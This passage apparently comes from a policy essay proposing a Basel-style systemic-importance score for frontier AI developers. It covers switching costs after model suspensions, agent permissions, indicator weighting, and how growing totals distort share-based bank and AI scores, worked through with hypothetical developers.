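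*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 88% of the business market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so an independent count would be preferable. *State of AI* (2026) finds that no single model dominates on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many developers' models. Both findings can be true, because each of the big companies sells several models and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to choose between models.

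### Who builds on a developer, and who is owed money

Like a bank, an AI developer has financial ties to other companies, but it also has customers whose products run on its models.

Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). By early April, more than 1,000 of them were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February, according to Futurum Group. Neither number distinguishes a law firm that uses a chatbot to tidy up letters from a hospital whose records software won't run without the model. A better indicator would be the number of products that would stop working without the developer's models, weighted by how many people use each one. Anthropic may not be able to make this count alone, because customers can also reach its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft,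 as Sacra describes.

Financial ties are easier to add up. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models, and *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business among Anthropic's known obligations. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose an investment, a product and a very large customer. Amazon could probably absorb the loss, so a regulator should worry more about losses to firms that couldn't.

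*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. This arrangement is closer to the chains of debt that caused trouble in 2008. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and nobody else wanted the chips, Broadcom could have to pay up to $29 billion, and the lenders would have no guarantee for the remaining $6 billion or so.

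Regulators could value the same contract differently even when its price is clear. SpaceX's prospectus shows that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A regulator could count a year of payments ($15 billion) or only the three months protected by the notice period (about $3.75 billion). The higher figure may be closer to the damage a cancellation would cause if SpaceX has borrowed or built expecting the payments to continue.

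An ownership indicator based on voting rights would also miss companies that stand to lose a lot of money. For example, the main holders of Anthropic's Class N stock are strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and those shares carry almost no votes.

Suppliers that several developers share are a separate problem. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes how an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025. Mendonca and Baily have a similar concern about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip manufacturing. Relying on a fragile supplier makes a developer more likely to fail, but it doesn't make that failure more harmful. The systemically important firm in this case is the supplier. Shared suppliers should affect a developer's score mainly when its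 customers' backup model runs on the same cloud, because the backup would then go down too.

### What happened when Fable 5 disappeared

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone, though Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available (Kahn). Fable 5 came back on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

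*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to compare 297 programmers who had worked with Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The study examined their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and the share merged within seven days.

While Fable 5 was first available, 82.3% of its users' requests named it. During the suspension, only 0.9% named it and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After adjusting for changes in the comparison group, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the real effect could be zero. The programmers also didn't slow down during the suspension. They each opened 5.0 requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

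These customers coped well with losing a model, but most of the requests came from another Anthropic model, which people could use with the same account and tools. Hua tracked models through the labels that Anthropic's coding tool adds, so the 74.6% figure doesn't measure how many people tried a rival's product. The merge rate could also stay high if the work got slightly worse. In a sample of 2,019 requests, programmers merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, and they might not have noticed a small drop in quality.

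Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported a British member of Parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, but few of them can have come to depend on the model in that time. Gartner (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, judged the immediate impact to be limited for that reason. Gartner told companies to separate work that another model could do from work that only a frontier model could do, which might have to go back to people. The number of tasks in the second group would be a useful indicator.

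Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also seems to have done little harm to programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarizes an earlier study that found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian programmers' work over a short period. But people relied on AI much less in 2023, when the technology was new.

A closer test of losing a whole developer began in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so they couldn't fall back on Opus 4.8. How long the agencies took to replace each system, and what stopped working in the meantime, would be better evidence of substitutability than the June suspension.

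### How long it takes to change models

Developers regularly retire old models, which provides evidence on products that customers had used for longer. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined changes to open-source software when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down models. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days after it.

Some of these products had no active users, so it doesn't follow that most were broken for 39 days. Two people checked a sample by hand and classified 40% of the late changes as repairs to software in use. Some failures were also easy to miss, as when a program for identifying dog breeds started answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

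Longer notice helped a lot. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. A bankruptcy or government order might come with no notice, so customers would probably do worse than in Kim's data.

Kim also found that only 8% of the changes moved a program to another company's model, while 16% added a second company's model alongside the first. These results suggest that most customers stay with a developer if it offers a successor, but they don't show how many could leave if it didn't. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, instead saw the June shutdown as an opening for cheaper Chinese models.

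The work needed to switch depends heavily on the type of product. The median change added 6 lines of code for programs that simply sent instructions to a model, 63 for those that used agents, 155 for those that first searched a collection of documents, and 693 for those that relied on a fine-tuned model, one given extra training for the customer's purpose. A regulator could use product type to make a rough estimate of switching costs.

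Counting lines of code leaves out the time needed to test the replacement, and some testing is necessary. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) used 50 test cases to compare retired models with the replacements their host recommended, and concluded that nobody should assume they behave alike. The models ran with different settings, so the warning is narrow, but it is sensible for a bank or hospital.

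Some customers have prepared to switch between models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. In Kim's sample, by contrast, only 3% of the changes were to programs that already had a software layer for switching between models. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably better prepared than most.

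Prices are harder to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that customers pay extra to avoid the trouble of switching providers, such as losing their chat history or having to set up an agent's permissions again. It cites OpenRouter data from mid-2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the text and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. But switching models on OpenRouter is easy, so customers there may have paid more because they thought the closed models were better.

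A regulator could multiply the number of customers by the time each would need to find a replacement, instead of relying on market share as Basel does. In an invented example, a chatbot company has 1,000 business customers who could each replace it in two days, and a specialist in medical software has 200 who would each need 60 days. The chatbot company has five times as many customers, but its closure would cause 2,000 customer-days of disruption, compared with 12,000 for the specialist. Customers would have to practice switching for the estimates to be reliable.

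This indicator would also give little weight to large customers with models of their own. Meta and Microsoft, for example, want their employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude (Hale, 2026). They may spend a lot on it now, but they would be among the last companies to suffer if it disappeared.

### Agents with access to other systems

The closest equivalent to a bank's complexity is the work that a developer's agents do inside other organizations without a person approving each step. If an agent stops halfway through a task, it may leave some records changed and others not, and the customer has to work out what it had done.

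This kind of use seems to be growing. *State of AI* reports more multi-step requests and more use of tools in sequence. Sacra notes that customers can connect Anthropic's models to outside data and build agents around their own business systems.

A regulator could count the agents that have permission to change files, send payments or install software. Mehta would give the highest autonomy rating to systems with unrestricted use of tools, broad network access and the ability to keep working for a long time. Gartner advises companies to consider how easily someone could reverse what a system does, which may be more useful. A company can turn off an agent at any time if it only drafts refunds for an employee to approve, but turning off an agent that sends refunds itself won't recover the money already sent.

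A simple count of agents would still be misleading, because one agent that can disconnect part of an electricity network matters more than thousands that sort email. Complexity also overlaps with interconnectedness, because a developer's agents are mostly in its customers' systems, whereas a bank's complicated assets are on its own books. The same AI product could therefore raise both scores. Complexity is worth including despite this overlap because it covers some of the damage from tampering. An attacker who took over a developer's agents could immediately use every permission customers had given those agents.

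### Customers in other countries

The June order showed that a decision in one country can cut off customers everywhere else. Birchall quotes Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, as saying almost nobody had taken that possibility seriously beforehand.

The natural indicators are the numbers of users and business customers a developer has outside its home country, but published figures don't quite provide them. Anthropic says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, but it doesn't give the region's share of the total. *State of AI* reports that Asia's share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 13% to 31%, but this figure combines all developers. Nolan reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from other countries, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI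 computing infrastructure. These figures show that Europe is dependent, but a regulator can't use them to tell whether it depends more on OpenAI or on Anthropic.

The number of users is a better measure than revenue here because a developer may earn little in a poor country where many people rely on it, as Öhman and Aggarwal pointed out about Facebook. A regulator should also consider which countries the alternatives come from. A German hospital that uses one American model and keeps another as a backup is well protected if one developer goes bankrupt, but an American export order could cut off access to both models.

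### Five hypothetical developers

Suppose five invented companies, A to E, make up the whole AI industry, and regulators have already combined the indicators in each category into one share. A is a large developer with customers around the world. B sells mainly to businesses that have built their products around its models. C trains large models but sells nothing. D publishes open weights and has little revenue, though many people abroad build on its models. E is a cloud company that also develops AI.

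All the figures in this hypothetical example are percentages except the scores.

| Developer | Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Cross-border | Score | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 3,200 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 2,900 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1,100 | 3 |
| E | 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 2,200 | 32 |

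The calculation is the same as for banks, but without Basel's cap on substitutability. A's five shares average 32%, and 32% of 10,000 is 3,200 points. The scores are much higher than banks' scores because five companies divide the 10,000 points instead of nearly 80, so Basel's cutoff of 130 points would not be a useful threshold here.

The composite score ranks the companies A, B, E, D, C. Size alone ranks them A, E, B, C, D, and revenue alone ranks them A, E, B, D, C. A comes first in all three rankings, so a composite score isn't needed to identify it. The composite ranking differs from the revenue ranking only in placing B ahead of E.

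B is smaller than E and earns less, but its customers would have more trouble leaving. Of B's 700-point lead, 400 points come from substitutability, the category with some of the weakest data. If regulators used revenue share to measure substitutability, much as Basel uses market share, B's figure would fall from 45% to 25% and E's would rise from 25% to 32%. B would still lead, by 2,500 points to 2,340, but a modest error in the other categories could reverse the order.

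E's score also depends on what counts as its AI business. If A and B rent their computing power from E, an outage at E could stop all three. The shares in the table cover only the models E develops, so they understate the damage its failure would do. A regulator could add the models E hosts, but it would then be scoring E as a supplier as well as a developer.

### Does capability need a sixth category?

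C comes last with 600 points because almost nobody outside the company would notice if it closed. Yet its model could be the most dangerous of the five if someone stole it. Anthropic's Mythos was a real model in a similar position. Kahn recalls that when Anthropic first presented Mythos, it said the model was too dangerous to release widely. An indicator based on use would have given Mythos a very low score at that stage.

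One answer is to add dangerous capability as a sixth category with the same weight as the others. Suppose C had the only dangerous model in the hypothetical industry, meaning one that thieves could use for a catastrophe, and therefore got 100% of the new category. Its score would be (15 + 0 + 0 + 15 + 0 + 100) ÷ 6, or 21.7%, which is 2,167 points. C would rank third, behind A with 2,667 points and B with 2,417, although neither of them has a dangerous model.

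Shares also measure danger poorly. If two developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, each has a 50% share. When two more developers catch up, each share falls to 25%, but stealing any one of the models would do as much damage as before, and thieves now have four targets. Shares work better for payments, because a bank is easier to replace when other banks handle more payments.

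It would be better to rate capability on an absolute scale and publish the rating beside the composite score. A high rating could then bring stricter security duties even if a developer had no customers. Testers would need to examine the model without its safeguards, since a thief could use it that way. Fable 5, for example, is Mythos with safeguards that block its strongest hacking abilities, and the government issued its order after learning of a way around them. Anthropic replied that people could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that was right, the bypass added little danger, so a capability rating should also account for what anyone can already do with models on sale.

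## How much do the weights and the way of combining indicators change the ranking?

In the hypothetical AI industry, equal weights give developer A 3,200 points and developer B 2,900. A leads only because of size, since the two have the same total across interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. If a regulator left size out because it thought the other four categories already reflected it, A and B would tie. Regulators have not yet had to choose such weights for AI developers, but the Basel Committee has chosen them for banks, and critics have objected to its choice since at least 2013.

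### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

Even when every category has the same weight, the scores depend on how the categories are defined. Suppose the AI regulator splits size into three categories (computing power, spending and users), and A and B have the same share of each as they had of size. With seven equally weighted categories, A's lead grows from 300 points to 643.

Correlated categories can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. In *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016) collected figures for 106 large banks at the end of 2014. Size and interconnectedness had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so a bank's size largely predicted its interconnectedness score. Size was also fairly closely correlated with complexity (0.74) and cross-border activity (0.69).

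Including several indicators that rise with a bank's size may be less of a mistake than it looks, because the score counts size twice only if two of them stand for the same harm. A big bank's failure can hurt people in two separate ways, because other banks can't replace all its lending and because the failed bank owes them money. A regulator would want to count both.

The other problem is that banks differ much more in some categories than in others. Suppose a teacher averages two exams. Every student scores between 48 and 52 on the first and between 10 and 90 on the second. Each exam counts for half the grade, but the second decides almost the entire ranking.

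The table shows how this works for banks. The standard deviation measures how widely the banks' scores vary. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations and correlations that Benoit and colleagues report. It shows each category's covariance with the final score (how strongly the two rise and fall together from bank to bank) as a share of the total for all five categories.

| Category | Weight | Standard deviation, in points | Share of the differences in final scores |
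|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | 100 | 17% |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | 96 | 17% |
| Substitutability, with the cap | 20% | 124 | 19% |
| Complexity | 20% | 152 | 26% |
| Cross-border activity | 20% | 135 | 21% |

Complexity had about one and a half times as much influence as size, although the Basel Committee meant them to count equally. A few banks held most of the privately negotiated derivatives, one of the measures of complexity, so the typical bank's share was less than a tenth of the average. Total exposures, the measure of size, were much more evenly spread.

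### Dividing each category by its spread

Benoit and colleagues propose a simple correction, which researchers in education and psychology have used since the 1970s to combine test results:

**Standardized score = average of (category score ÷ that category's standard deviation)**

With the 2014 figures, this method picked the same 30 banks as the official list but put some of them in different buckets. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China would have needed €8.4 billion more capital and Bank of America €5.2 billion more, while HSBC would have needed €5.0 billion less. Total surcharges would have risen only slightly, from €259 billion to €266 billion.

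Those amounts probably exaggerate how much the weights matter. Standardized scores are in different units, so Benoit and colleagues had to draw new buckets, and they put the boundaries at large gaps between banks' scores. Bank of America ranked seventh under both methods, so its higher surcharge came more from the new boundaries than from its rank. The Chinese bank moved up one place and HSBC moved down one. With the previous year's figures, however, the method changed the list, adding one bank and removing two.

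The journal version, *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (2019), covers 119 banks and also concludes that the official method severely distorts how much capital each bank needs.

Benoit and colleagues present standardizing as free of arbitrary choices. That claim would be hard to defend for substitutability, because standardizing assumes that every category should influence the ranking equally. If one bank came to hold half of the world's securities in custody, the spread in substitutability scores would widen, so each percentage point of market share would add less to a bank's score even though the concentration had become more dangerous.

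*Smart Systemic-Risk Scores* (Benoit, 2022) goes further and sets the weights so that every category accounts for the same share of the differences in final scores. All five rows in the last column of the table would be 20%. This method allows for correlations between categories as well as the spread of scores within each, but the same objection applies.

### The 500-point cap on substitutability

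Without the cap, substitutability would have the widest spread of any category, with a standard deviation of 183 points in the 2014 figures. Its highest score was 1,168, compared with 421 for size. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision added the cap after seeing in three years of data how strongly the category affected banks that dominated payments, underwriting or custody. The cap limits what substitutability can add to a final score to 100 points, the width of one bucket.

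Without the cap, the Committee's example bank would score 350 instead of 283, and its surcharge would be 2% instead of 1.5%. Because of the cap, the bank could also give up 40% of its business in this category, or double it, without changing its score.

Four banks were over the substitutability cap in the 2014 figures: JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. Benoit and colleagues calculated that without the cap, JPMorgan would have scored 629 instead of 495, and Citigroup 495 instead of 427. Each would have moved up a bucket, and the two together would have needed about €17 billion more capital. *Substitutability cap spares JP Morgan higher capital add-on*, Risk Quantum's analysis of another year's scores, found the same four banks at the cap.

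In March 2017 the Committee proposed removing the cap because the cap weakened banks' incentive to become less important to the system. The Clearing House (2017), an association owned by the largest commercial banks, objected that the change would mainly affect four American banks. It argued that customers could replace these services more easily than the Committee assumed, since large companies already use several payment providers and customers own the securities that banks hold in custody. But customers might still have trouble trading their securities while moving them to another bank, and The Clearing House accepted that there could be a transition period.

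Two days later, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) wrote to the Committee in favor of removing the cap, but agreed with the banks that removing it and changing nothing else would give substitutability too much influence. They warned that custody banks might then lower their scores by closing some of their business in repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities, leaving that market more concentrated. They proposed removing the cap and standardizing the categories.

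The Committee kept the cap in its July 2018 revision. It gave no reason, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Basel Committee Issues Revised G-SIB Assessment Framework* (2018), but it promised to look for another way to measure substitutability so that it could drop the cap at the next review, due by 2021. That review did not take place as planned. After the pandemic interrupted its work, the Committee replaced the three-year reviews with continuous monitoring, a change it had proposed in *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021). The cap is still in force, and alternatives to it are on the list of things to monitor.

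An AI regulator that allowed caps could expect requests for more. Benoit and colleagues point out that any bank with a very high score in one category has a reason to lobby for a cap on that category. When the researchers capped the 20 highest values in all five categories, total surcharges fell by nearly €140 billion, more than half.

### When to average and when to multiply

An average lets a high value in one category make up for a low value in another. B has only 15% of the hypothetical industry's cross-border activity, but its 45% for substitutability more than makes up for it. A geometric mean allows less of this compensation. It multiplies the five shares together and takes the fifth root, so a developer with a zero in any category gets a zero overall. C, the laboratory with no customers, drops from 600 points to zero.

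A geometric mean is also very sensitive to small amounts. If C had 0.1% of each of the three categories where it now has nothing, its geometric score would rise from 0 to 74 points, while its average would rise by only 6 points. A regulator would therefore have to measure even a handful of test customers precisely at a company that hardly anyone uses.

Whether it is better to multiply or add indicators depends on how the harm happens. For an outage, it makes sense to multiply the number of customers by the time each needs to switch, because nobody suffers if either is zero. It makes sense to add the harm from a developer's unpaid debts to the harm from its customers' broken software, because a developer could cause either one without the other. A regulator could therefore multiply the indicators for each kind of failure, then add the results. C would correctly get a zero for outages but could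 still get a high value for theft.

Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk is a product of three factors: training compute, autonomy and reach. In a worked example, a developer uses a model internally as a research agent. The model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and Mehta gives it 0.70 for autonomy. Its reach is only 0.15, because about 400 researchers use it, though it can also write to a system that feeds into the company's products. The result is:

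**3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵**

That is below 5 × 10²⁵, where the strictest tier begins in the example. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so Mehta uses the upper end of each estimate, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The result doubles to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier. Neither estimate doubled by itself, but uncertainty builds up when the estimates are multiplied. Using the upper estimates when disclosure is partial gives developers a good reason to disclose more.

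Mehta's minimum reach for isolated models is supposed to be small, but the paper doesn't give a number. A small minimum would keep C's result above zero without making C a priority. Suppose C's model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has an autonomy of 0.9. With a minimum reach of 0.05, its result would be 9 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth of what the strictest tier requires. The minimum would have to be about 0.28 to put C in that tier, which is higher than the upper estimate of reach for the model in Mehta's example, even though that model is already in use.

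### Five ways to rank the hypothetical developers

The next table applies these methods to the five invented companies. The standardized scores are scaled to add up to 10,000, like the ordinary ones.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3,200 | 2,900 | 600 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Double weight on substitutability | 3,083 | 3,167 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Size left out | 3,125 | 3,125 | 375 | 1,250 | 2,125 |
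| Standardized categories | 3,225 | 2,809 | 724 | 1,052 | 2,190 |
| Geometric mean | 3,160 | 2,693 | 0 | 859 | 2,187 |

E is third, D fourth and C last every time, so only the order of A and B is in doubt. B takes the lead once substitutability counts for more than about 30% of the score, if the other four categories share the rest equally. Standardizing cuts the weight of substitutability to about 15%, because the five companies differ most in that category, and so widens A's lead. It would therefore move the score in the wrong direction for a regulator who believed that difficulty of switching was the main danger.

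The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, is the standard guide to testing such scores. It recommends recalculating the ranking with different indicators, weights and ways of combining them, preferably changing several at once, and reporting how much each rank changes.

One such test for the hypothetical developers considers every possible way of dividing 100% of the weight among the five categories and treats them all as equally likely. A then ranks above B in about 68% of cases, B above E in about 95%, and D above C in about 80%. A never falls below second place, because only B has a larger share than A in any category. A regulator could be confident that A and B both belong near the top, but would have little basis for giving one heavier duties than the other. Wide buckets would help, as long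 as no boundary fell between the two.

This test is harsh because it includes weights that nobody would propose, such as 90% on cross-border activity. It also treats the shares as correct. A full test would vary them too, especially those for substitutability.

### What experts and harm data could settle

A regulator could narrow the range of weights by asking experts how many percentage points of the industry's foreign users would be as worrying as one percentage point of the customers who can't switch. This would be better than asking how "important" each category is because, as the handbook explains, the weights in an average are rates of exchange. If nearly all the experts' answers put substitutability's weight below 30%, A would come first. If the answers fell on both sides of 30%, the regulator should treat A and B as tied.

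Experts can't settle how to weigh harm to hospitals against harm to finance, because that is partly a question of values. They might also agree and still be wrong, since none of them has seen a frontier developer fail.

Data can help check their answers. Covas (2017), in *Rationale for Keeping the Cap on the Substitutability Category*, compared American banks' scores with a measure of systemic risk based on market data and supported keeping the cap. The Clearing House published the study while it was campaigning to keep the cap, so an independent replication would be useful. Market prices are also an imperfect test because they reflect how likely investors think a bank is to get into trouble, as well as how much damage it would do.

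For AI, records of outages and retired models would be more direct evidence. There are too few frontier developers to estimate five weights by comparing developers, but they have thousands of customers. A regulator could compare those customers to find out whether a 60-day switch does 30 times as much damage as a two-day switch, or whether most of the damage comes in the first week. The answer would improve how the score combines customer numbers with switching times.

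It would provide much less information about bankruptcy or theft. If regulators chose the weights that best matched the recorded harm, the result would mostly reflect frequent kinds of failure. The record might contain hundreds of short outages and no theft of a frontier model, and C would then rank last however dangerous its model was.

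## What happens when each score is a share of a fast-growing total?

A developer's score in the hypothetical AI industry is a share of a total that includes its rivals, so it can change even if the regulator's weights and the developer's own business stay the same. Bank scores work the same way. The banks in the Basel sample divide 10,000 points among themselves (slightly fewer in practice, because of the cap on substitutability), so one bank can gain points only if others lose them, and no score changes if every bank doubles in size.

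This is fine for ranking banks in a given year. But the scores can't show whether banks as a group have become more dangerous.

### How the bank totals have grown

The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals for every year since 2013. The table shows five of them, in trillions of euros.

| Indicator | End of 2013 | End of 2017 | End of 2024 | Change, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 66.3 | 73.0 | 112.3 | +69% |
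| Assets under custody | 100.0 | 142.6 | 227.9 | +128% |
| Payments activity | 1,850.8 | 2,041.8 | 3,448.9 | +86% |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 640.0 | 502.6 | 715.9 | +12% |
| Level 3 assets | 0.595 | 0.387 | 0.756 | +27% |

Some of this growth comes from the 2018 revision, which brought insurance subsidiaries into several of the figures.

A bank with €2 trillion of exposures at the end of 2013 had 302 points for size. If it still had €2 trillion at the end of 2024, it would have had 178. To keep its 302 points, it would have had to grow to about €3.4 trillion.

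The total for Level 3 assets, which are hard to value, fell by about a third and then nearly doubled. A bank that held €30 billion of them throughout would have seen its score on that indicator rise from 504 points to 775 and then fall to 397. Its final score would have risen by 18 points and then fallen by 25 because other banks' holdings changed. Changes of that size could move a bank near a threshold into a different bucket.

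*G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024), a Basel Committee working paper, also found that most indicators had grown more slowly in Europe and the Americas than in the rest of the world. A European bank that grows only as fast as its neighbors will therefore tend to see its score fall as banks in Asia grow faster. *Almost G-Sibs*, an analysis of one year's scores, found three Chinese banks close to the 130-point cutoff while some American and European banks lost ground. One of the three, Bank of Communications, joined the list in 2023, according to 第一财经.

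Exchange rates can have a similar effect. Suppose American banks hold 30% of the sample's exposures, entirely in dollars, and the dollar rises 10% against the euro. An American bank with 300 points for size goes up to 320 and a French bank with 300 goes down to 291, although neither has made a new loan.

These effects are usually modest for banks. As in 2026, most moves between buckets in 2025 reflected the banks' own activity (Financial Stability Board, 2025).

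### The American score with fixed coefficients

The United States gives its G-SIBs two scores and applies the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score. Method 2 replaces the changing world totals with fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve based on the average of the totals at the end of 2012 and 2013. A bank's Method 2 score therefore depends only on its own figures.

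The Federal Reserve chose this approach in 2015 to make the scores more predictable, so a bank could work out how much a change in its business would lower its surcharge. It acknowledged at the time that inflation and economic growth could raise scores without any change in risk.

The effect builds up over time. Suppose a bank scores 400 points under Method 2 and all its indicators grow by 5% a year. Leaving aside short-term funding, which has its own formula, its score reaches 652 after ten years. That moves it up three bands and raises its surcharge by 1.5 percentage points. Its Basel score stays the same if the other banks in the world grow at the same rate.

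The Method 1 and Method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs moved roughly in parallel until the end of 2019. Over the next five years, their combined Method 2 scores rose by 18%, while their combined Method 1 scores fell by 3%. Banks' balance sheets expanded unusually fast from 2020, as governments and central banks responded to the pandemic.

### The 2026 proposal to update the coefficients

The Federal Reserve set its correction equal to the gap of about 20 percentage points, which is why it proposed dividing by 1.2. It argued that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept", so banks that grow no faster than the economy should not get higher scores.

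After the one-time cut, the coefficients would follow the American economy automatically:

**New coefficient = starting coefficient ÷ (average GDP over the latest three years ÷ average GDP over the three starting years)**

GDP here is the dollar value of everything the economy produces, without adjusting for inflation. If the three-year average of GDP rose by 5%, a bank whose indicators also rose by 5% would keep the same score. The Federal Reserve would not raise the coefficients when that average was falling, because that would increase capital requirements during a downturn. It also asked for comments on tying the coefficients to consumer prices instead. Prices usually rise more slowly than GDP, so if a bank grew with the economy, its score would still rise.

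The proposal would change the short-term funding score in the opposite direction. The Federal Reserve now divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank that doubles both keeps the same score. Under the proposal, the score would depend on the dollar amount of funding, so that bank's score would double.

Banks want a larger correction. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* argues for adjusting the coefficients for all the economic growth since the end of 2012, which it puts at 91%. By its estimate, the average American surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 1.7%, compared with 2.3% under the proposal. Even 1.7% would be above the 1.4% that Method 1 produces.

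Critics see the same arithmetic as a reason for caution. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* calculated that if the coefficients had followed GDP since 2015, they would have been 39.4% lower by 2025. That would have taken 1,433 points off the banks' scores, more than double the 606 points that the proposed cut would remove.

I think

 the weak point in the Federal Reserve's case is its use of Method 1 as the benchmark. If every large bank in the world had doubled its risky business since 2019, Method 1 scores would have stayed flat, so flat scores are poor evidence that risk stayed flat. Dividing by 1.2 treats growth that American banks shared with foreign ones as harmless. Some of it may have been, but the comparison can't show how much.

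On December 1, Federal Reserve vice chair Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rule shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The next day, Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026) reported that six American banks faced higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under Basel's.

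### What growth does to the five hypothetical developers

The next table uses the same hypothetical AI industry as before and changes only the size category. The last two columns weight all five categories equally.

| Developer | Size share now | If all five quadruple | If only A doubles | Score now | Score if only A doubles in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 35% | 51.9% | 3,200 | 3,537 |
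| B | 20% | 20% | 14.8% | 2,900 | 2,796 |
| C | 15% | 15% | 11.1% | 600 | 522 |
| D | 5% | 5% | 3.7% | 1,100 | 1,074 |
| E | 25% | 25% | 18.5% | 2,200 | 2,070 |

If all five developers quadruple, four times as much business depends on AI, but no score changes. If only A doubles, B's share of size falls from 20% to 14.8%, although B has the same customers and computing power as before.

B's lower share partly reflects a real drop in its importance. If B closed today, the other four developers would have to handle 25% more business (20 ÷ 80). After A's expansion, they would have to handle only 17% more (20 ÷ 115), so B's customers might find a replacement sooner. But just as many hospitals and companies would lose their service on the first day.

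These swings are much larger than in banking because there are so few developers. When a bank with 3% of the total doubles, every other bank's share falls by about 3%. When A doubles, every other developer's share of size falls by 26%. Adding a company to the sample has a similar effect. If the regulator added a foreign developer as large as E, the other five would each lose a fifth of their share of size.

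An index based on GDP would not solve this problem for AI. If the five developers quadrupled in size while the economy grew by 5%, a GDP-adjusted score would rise to 3.8 times its old level, compared with 4 times for an unadjusted score. Bank totals and GDP have grown at broadly similar rates, so the choice between them matters less for banks.

### Why the 130-point cutoff can't be copied

The average score among 75 banks is about 133 points (10,000 ÷ 75), close to the Basel cutoff of 130. The average among five developers is 2,000. A cutoff of 130 would put all five on the list, including C, which has no customers.

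A regulator could instead set the cutoff at the same fraction of the average, which would be 1,950 points for five developers. A, B and E would qualify. Buckets scaled in the same way would be 1,500 points wide, so all three would be in the lowest one. That seems reasonable, because a change in weights can easily reverse the order of A and B.

But this cutoff would depend on how many companies are in the sample. If ten tiny startups joined, the average would fall to 667 points and the cutoff to 650. D would then qualify with its 1,100 points, although nothing about D had changed. The Basel Committee avoids this by keeping its cutoff at 130, which works because its sample stays roughly the same size.

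Even with a fixed cutoff of 1,950, a developer could drop off the list because a rival grew. If A doubled its amount on every indicator, E's score would fall from 2,200 to 1,671. E would lose its extra duties even though just as many people relied on it.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

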